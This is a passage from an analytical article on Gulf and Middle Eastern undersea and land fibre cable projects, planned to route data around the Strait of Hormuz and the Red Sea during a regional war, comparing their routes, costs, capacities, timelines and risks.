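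The cable's original route goes up the Red Sea to Ras Ghareb in Egypt. The cable has landed on both Egyptian coasts, and Telecom Egypt has connected the two landing stations overland. But the southern Red Sea section is missing, as it is on 2Africa, so the consortium planned a bypass through the Strait of Hormuz to Bahrain and then overland across Saudi Arabia. Data would presumably rejoin the cable at Yanbu, on the Saudi Red Sea coast, and continue north to Egypt. The bypass would avoid Yemen but still depend on the northern Red Sea.

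The undersea part of the bypass is a 1,400 km branch called Al Khaleej, which links Oman, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain. Bahrain's Batelco and the Emirati group e& operate it jointly, according to a PrivacyTools copy of Wikipedia's article. That article and an industry blog post, *SMW6 RFS 2Q2026* (2025), listed its expected opening as the second quarter of 2026.

The war began a month before that quarter. By mid-March the bypass appeared to be delayed, according to Mauldin, and Total Telecom reported that analysts had told Bloomberg the project was on hold. The consortium does not seem to have announced an opening since. It is unclear how much of Al Khaleej was already on the seabed. Work on the cable was probably well advanced, since it was due within months, but Pearls was also well advanced when it was paused.

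Sea-Me-We 6 now has two unfinished routes to Europe, and a different conflict blocks each. Its eastern part is still useful, and Pakistan has already opened its own connection. The consortium could in principle bring data ashore at Barka, Al Khaleej's landing in Oman outside the strait, and carry it overland to Saudi Arabia, but there is no public sign that it plans to.

### Fibre in Gulf

In January 2025, Ooredoo announced Fibre in Gulf (FIG), a loop of about 1,900 km that would connect Qatar, the UAE, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman and Iraq. Data on a loop can travel in either direction, so one break does not cut a country off. Ooredoo promises up to 720 Tbit/s over 24 fibre pairs, or 30 Tbit/s per pair, which is plausible for such a short cable.

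According to Data Center Dynamics, ASN is also the contractor for FIG, which is planned for completion in the last quarter of 2027. When the Gulf becomes safe, ASN will have two cables to work on there, of which Pearls is much closer to completion.

Hancock puts Ooredoo's investment in FIG at over $500 million, but the undersea loop alone may cost less. Shafaq News' *Iraq joins Qatar’s $500M network initiative* describes a plan of the same size that covers several projects, including land routes between Iraq, Oman and Turkey.

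Fakhroo, Ooredoo's chief executive, told Hancock that FIG would be the first cable between Asia and Europe to avoid both the Suez Canal and the Bab al-Mandeb. Hancock (2026) points out in *The Gulf wants to break free from the world’s data chokepoints* that this route has its own weakness, because it would enter the Gulf through Hormuz. Fakhroo thinks the war has strengthened the case for FIG. The war has shown why customers want more routes, but it has also closed Hormuz, which FIG would have to pass through.

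#### How the project continues on land

Ooredoo can't get cable ships into the Gulf, so it is doing the work that doesn't require them. Fakhroo said in August that the company was buying cable, surveying the seabed in other areas and building the land routes. It is also preparing the landing stations. In May the Emirati operator du agreed to bring FIG ashore at one of its stations, and Ooredoo moved ahead with stations in Qatar and Iraq, according to Converge Digest (2026).

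Much of the recent activity is in Iraq, which connects FIG to Turkey and Europe. In September an Iraqi state telecoms company agreed to let Ooredoo send data across the country (Lee, 2026, *Transit Cable Deal Links Gulf to Europe via Iraq*). The following month Ooredoo's new fibre company, OFN, agreed to buy several pairs of dark fibre from iQ Networks, an Iraqi operator. Dark fibre is installed cable with no equipment sending light through it. OFN will connect these pairs to FIG's landing in Iraq and run the route north towards Turkey (Tanner, *OFN and iQ to create terrestrial fibre link across Iraq*). The plan still needs government approval (Lee, 2026, *New Fibre Route to Link Gulf and Europe via Iraq*).

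Buying dark fibre lets OFN install its own equipment and choose its own capacity. This matters because iQ's whole transit network had only just passed 1 Tbit/s when iQ signed a similar deal with Gulf Bridge International (GBI), according to Developing Telecoms' *iQ Networks, GBI sign dark fibre deal*. One pair at FIG's planned rate would carry about 30 times as much. Four pairs would carry 120 Tbit/s, which is still only a sixth of FIG's maximum, but this need not be a problem because much of FIG's traffic would stay within the Gulf.

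The land route could also be useful before the undersea loop exists, because older cables and Kuwait's land link already bring data to Iraq.

In the same interview, Fakhroo said that some markets, "such as Iraq", were somewhat on hold or delayed, but would not be the main source of Ooredoo's growth over the next two to three years. That understates Iraq's importance to FIG, which would be only a regional cable without a route through Iraq to Turkey. The autumn agreements suggest that the delay mainly affects bringing the cable ashore.

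### WorldLink

An Iraqi-Emirati consortium announced WorldLink in February 2026, less than two weeks before the war. Its three backers, according to Azhari's report for Reuters, are Tech 964 of Iraq, DIL Technologies of Iraqi Kurdistan and Breeze Investments of the UAE. They plan to spend $700 million of private money over five years. An undersea cable would run from Fujairah to Iraq's Faw peninsula, and a land cable would continue north to the Turkish border.

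Fujairah is outside the Strait of Hormuz, so this route has to pass through the strait. S&P Global (2026) instead writes that construction will begin in Abu Dhabi, with branches to Qatar, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The two accounts may describe different phases. The difference matters because a cable that started in Abu Dhabi and reached Fujairah over land would avoid the strait, though it would still need a ship in the Gulf.

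S&P Global expects the war may affect the timetable. The backers do not seem to have announced a start to the undersea work, a contractor or a capacity figure. Five years from the announcement is early 2031. Fakhroo says data flows through the region grow by about 30% a year. At that rate, they would more than triple before WorldLink was complete.

### SONIC, between Oman and Saudi Arabia

Ooredoo and stc are building the Saudi Oman Network Infrastructure Corridor (SONIC), a land cable that will connect the landing stations at Jeddah with data centres in Riyadh and Muscat. A cable from India could land on Oman's open coast, and its data could then cross the peninsula without passing Hormuz or the Bab al-Mandeb.

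Hancock gives the length as 1,931 km. That is too short for the whole route, because the straight-line distances from Jeddah to Riyadh and from Riyadh to Muscat total just over 2,000 km. The figure may cover only newly built sections, or it may be a mix-up with FIG, which is almost the same length.

The companies announced SONIC in February 2025 and expected to finish within 24 months, by about February 2027. Hancock still gave that schedule in August, after five months of war. Very little public information is available about the project's progress, capacity or cost.

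Data bound for Europe on SONIC has to continue from Jeddah over another route, either up the northern Red Sea to Egypt or overland through Jordan.

### SilkLink, across Syria

SilkLink would provide a land route to the Mediterranean. It would revive the Syrian part of JADI, an older land route named after Jeddah, Amman, Damascus and Istanbul, which the Syrian civil war severed, according to Steptoe. The plan is for more than 4,500 km of fibre in Syria, with a landing station at Tartus on the coast and connections to Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey. stc (2026) told the Saudi stock exchange in February that it would own 75% of the project and the Syrian Sovereign Fund 25%.

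stc's filing gives the value of the whole project as 3 billion riyals ($800 million), while Syrian officials and Reuters have put the cost at about $1 billion. The higher figure may simply be a generous rounding. It would also fit if the $800 million were only stc's 75% share, making the total $1.07 billion, but that would contradict the filing.

The money also pays for a similar length of secondary cable and five data centres with a capacity of 50 megawatts, according to *Le ministre des Télécommunications examine avec l’UIT le projet Silk Link* (Adnan, 2026).

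The project's progress is unclear. In October Syria's telecoms minister, Abdulsalam Haykal, was still discussing with an ITU official how to find partners and investment for SilkLink and a separate programme of data centre zones. The investment he sought may be for the zones, since stc had already committed itself to the cable. In November Haykal and the head of the ITU met and agreed to keep coordinating on the route, according to *La Syrie et l'UIT examinent le projet Silk Link* (Al Fawaz, 2026). Adnan and Al Fawaz both write for Syria's state news agency, and neither mentions any completed section.

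#### The way out from Tartus

SilkLink also needs a good connection from the Syrian coast to Europe. In September, Syrian Telecom, the Cypriot operator Cyta and UNIFI Communications of the United States signed an agreement for Ebla, an undersea cable from Tartus to Cyprus. *Syria, Cyprus sign agreement to establish Ebla submarine cable* (Jeles, 2026) reports that the cable will have 24 fibre pairs and an initial capacity of 31 Tbit/s, expandable to 370 Tbit/s. Survey work has begun, and the partners expect service to start in early 2028.

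Until then, Syria's 1995 cable to Cyprus can carry only about 2 Tbit/s. The failure of another cable, from Tartus to Alexandria, severely disrupted the internet across Syria in June. The state operator blamed "an act of sabotage", according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*. Data could also leave by land through Turkey if the companies finish that connection first.

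### Project Waterworth and Microsoft's plan

Meta announced Project Waterworth in February 2025. The cable will be more than 50,000 km long, with 24 fibre pairs, and will connect the United States, Brazil, South Africa, India and Australia. It will cross the Indian Ocean well south of Arabia, so neither Iran nor the Houthis control any water on its path. Meta called it a multi-year investment of several billion dollars. It seems likely to be finished around 2030, and no part appears to be in service yet.

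Waterworth would benefit the Gulf only indirectly, because it has no landing in the Gulf states. Data from Oman or Fujairah could travel to Mumbai on another cable and join Waterworth there. India would benefit much more, because it would have a large new path west if the Red Sea cables failed. The path to Europe would be long, since data would have to go around South Africa and then switch to another cable up the Atlantic.

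Waterworth could make the missing Red Sea section of 2Africa less urgent for Meta. It is much less of a substitute for Pearls, which serves countries that Waterworth does not reach.

Microsoft plans to invest more than $400 million in undersea and land connections across the Middle East by 2030, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report doesn't name any routes. The sum is less than the budget of FIG, SilkLink or WorldLink, so Microsoft may be planning to buy fibre or capacity from several owners. This would help it keep cloud traffic moving when a cable fails, a problem that affected Azure customers in September 2025.

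### The six routes side by side

| Route | Straits crossed | Countries crossed or connected | Capacity | Cost | Expected date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-Me-We 6, Gulf bypass | Hormuz | Oman, UAE, Qatar, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia | Over 100 Tbit/s on the main cable | About $600 million for the main cable | Second quarter of 2026 before the war | Delayed |
| Fibre in Gulf | Hormuz | The six Gulf Arab states and Iraq, then Turkey | Up to 720 Tbit/s | Over $500 million, perhaps including land routes | Late 2027 | Ships kept out; work on land continues |
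| WorldLink | Hormuz, if it starts at Fujairah | UAE, Iraq, Turkey | No figure found | $700 million | About 2031 | Announced; no sign of undersea work |
| SONIC | None | Oman, Saudi Arabia | No figure found | No figure found | About February 2027 | Under construction, progress unclear |
| SilkLink | None | Syria, with links to its neighbours | No total found; the Ebla cable starts at 31 Tbit/s | $800 million to $1 billion | First phase between August 2027 and February 2028 | Contract awarded, progress unclear |
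| Project Waterworth | Neither Hormuz nor Bab al-Mandeb | United States, Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia | 24 fibre pairs | Several billion dollars | Probably about 2030 | Not in service |

FIG's 720 Tbit/s is the maximum for the whole loop, while Ebla's 31 Tbit/s is the capacity its owners plan to switch on at first, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Whether land is better than sea

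Land cables can hold several times as many fibre pairs as undersea ones, which gives the owner of a land route more room to add capacity. But if the route joins several companies' networks end to end, the section with the least working capacity limits the whole route.

Steptoe says that land cables cost more to build, but the announced budgets seem to support this only in comparison with long ocean cables. SilkLink, a land cable, comes to about $178,000 per kilometre of main cable. Sea-Me-We 6, a long ocean cable, comes to only $28,000 because most of it lies in deep water and needs no burial, while FIG, a short cable in the shallow Gulf, comes to about $263,000. These figures are rough, since SilkLink's budget includes data centres and FIG's may include land routes.

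Permits are a problem for both. An undersea cable can avoid many governments by staying in international waters, but a land cable needs permission from every country it crosses, and often from landowners, railways or road authorities. Each country can also charge for transit or change its terms later. WorldLink's backers need Baghdad, the Kurdish authorities and Turkey to cooperate, and a dispute with any of them could stop the data as effectively as a cut in the cable.

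The clearest advantage of land cables is that they are quicker to repair. They break more often, mainly because people dig them up, but a crew can usually drive to the break and splice the fibre within a day or so. The two large Red Sea failures took five to six months to repair. A company that can tolerate several short interruptions a year may prefer them to one that lasts half a year.

Land cables are also easier to attack, since a saboteur can dig one up with a shovel. Mauldin warns that the fighting could damage land networks too, and Iran has fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia during the war. A buried cable is a poor target for a missile, but the buildings that amplify and direct its signals are more exposed. If those buildings were damaged, engineers could bring replacement equipment by road without waiting for a ship, insurance and a ceasefire.

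Satellites can supplement these cables but cannot replace them. Steptoe compares one 2Africa fibre pair, at 21 Tbit/s, to about a million low-orbit satellite connections, or 21 Mbit/s each. If one satellite could send down 100 Gbit/s, matching that pair would take 210 satellites serving the same region at once, and they would have to share a limited range of radio frequencies. In an emergency, a ministry or a bank could send its most important messages over a few satellite links, although it could not run a data centre over them. Steptoe's view that satellites suit households but not governments is therefore too strict for emergencies.

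### Which risks each route removes and adds

| Route | Risk removed | Risk added |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-Me-We 6, Gulf bypass | Houthi attacks and Yemeni permits | Iranian attacks and mines in the Gulf |
| Fibre in Gulf | The whole Red Sea and Egypt | Hormuz, and instability in Iraq |
| WorldLink | The whole Red Sea and Egypt | Probably Hormuz, and disputes between Baghdad and the Kurdish region |
| SONIC | Hormuz and the Bab al-Mandeb | Strikes on Saudi Arabia, and dependence on stc |
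| SilkLink | The Red Sea and Egypt, if data arrives through Jordan | Sabotage and renewed conflict in Syria |
| Project Waterworth | The entire Middle East | A longer path to Europe, and dependence on Meta |

The first three routes avoid the Red Sea, which was the greatest danger when their owners planned them, but they are exposed to the later danger in the Gulf. A customer with capacity on FIG and an older Red Sea cable would be safer than one with capacity on two Red Sea cables, because the two waterways may not close at the same time. But the risks are not independent, because Iran and the Houthis are allies.

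SONIC and SilkLink are most useful together, because data from India could then land in Oman, cross Saudi Arabia to Jordan and reach the Mediterranean at Tartus without passing through Hormuz, the Red Sea or Egypt. stc would have a share in nearly every part of this route. That should make the route easier to organise, but it would also give one Saudi state-controlled company a great deal of influence over price and access.

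Iraq could become a new bottleneck. FIG and WorldLink depend on it, GBI already uses it, and in November the Iraqi government signed two more transit agreements, with Etisalat of the UAE and Alliance Networks of Bahrain (Lee, 2026, *New Transit Deals to Route East-West Telecoms Cable through Iraq*). If these companies buy fibre in the same cables or use the same crossing into Turkey, several apparently separate routes could fail together, as the clustered cables in the Strait of Hormuz could.

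### What could carry traffic before 2028

GBI's North Express Route, a land route through Iraq, is already open. Iraq's communications minister commissioned it in November from GBI's control centre in Doha, according to Telecompaper's *Iraq commissions GBI's North Express Route*. GBI had an earlier path through Iraq, which du used in September 2025, so the new route may partly be an expansion. The Etisalat and Alliance agreements could also produce working connections in 2027. Data from the UAE and Bahrain can reach Iraq through cables inside the Gulf, or by land through Kuwait, without crossing the strait.

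**SONIC** is the most likely of the six to open before 2028. It needs no ships, and even if it finished nine months late, it would be ready in 2027. More cables on Oman's coast would make it more valuable, and Oman expects 12 more, according to TradeArabia's *Oman boosts global connectivity with 12 additional subsea cables*. The main reason for doubt is that almost no recent information about its construction is public.

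By late 2027, stc could have some Syrian sections of **SilkLink** working, but a large new route to Europe is unlikely before Ebla is ready in 2028. A finished link to Turkey would be the best reason to expect that route sooner.

**Sea-Me-We 6's** Gulf bypass could open in late 2027 if a lasting calm begins early that year and most of the cable is already in place. Neither condition is certain, and the bypass seems more likely to open after 2027.

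**FIG** will probably miss its completion date of late 2027, which Ooredoo was still giving in August. Ships would have to lay and bury about 1,900 km of cable, much of it in waters they can't enter, and ASN also has to finish Pearls. If the Gulf became safe in January 2027, the full loop would be unlikely to open before 2028, and each month of fighting delays it further. The land section in Iraq could be ready much earlier.

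WorldLink and Project Waterworth are too far off to help before 2028. Microsoft could benefit somewhat by then because it can buy capacity on a land route that already works.
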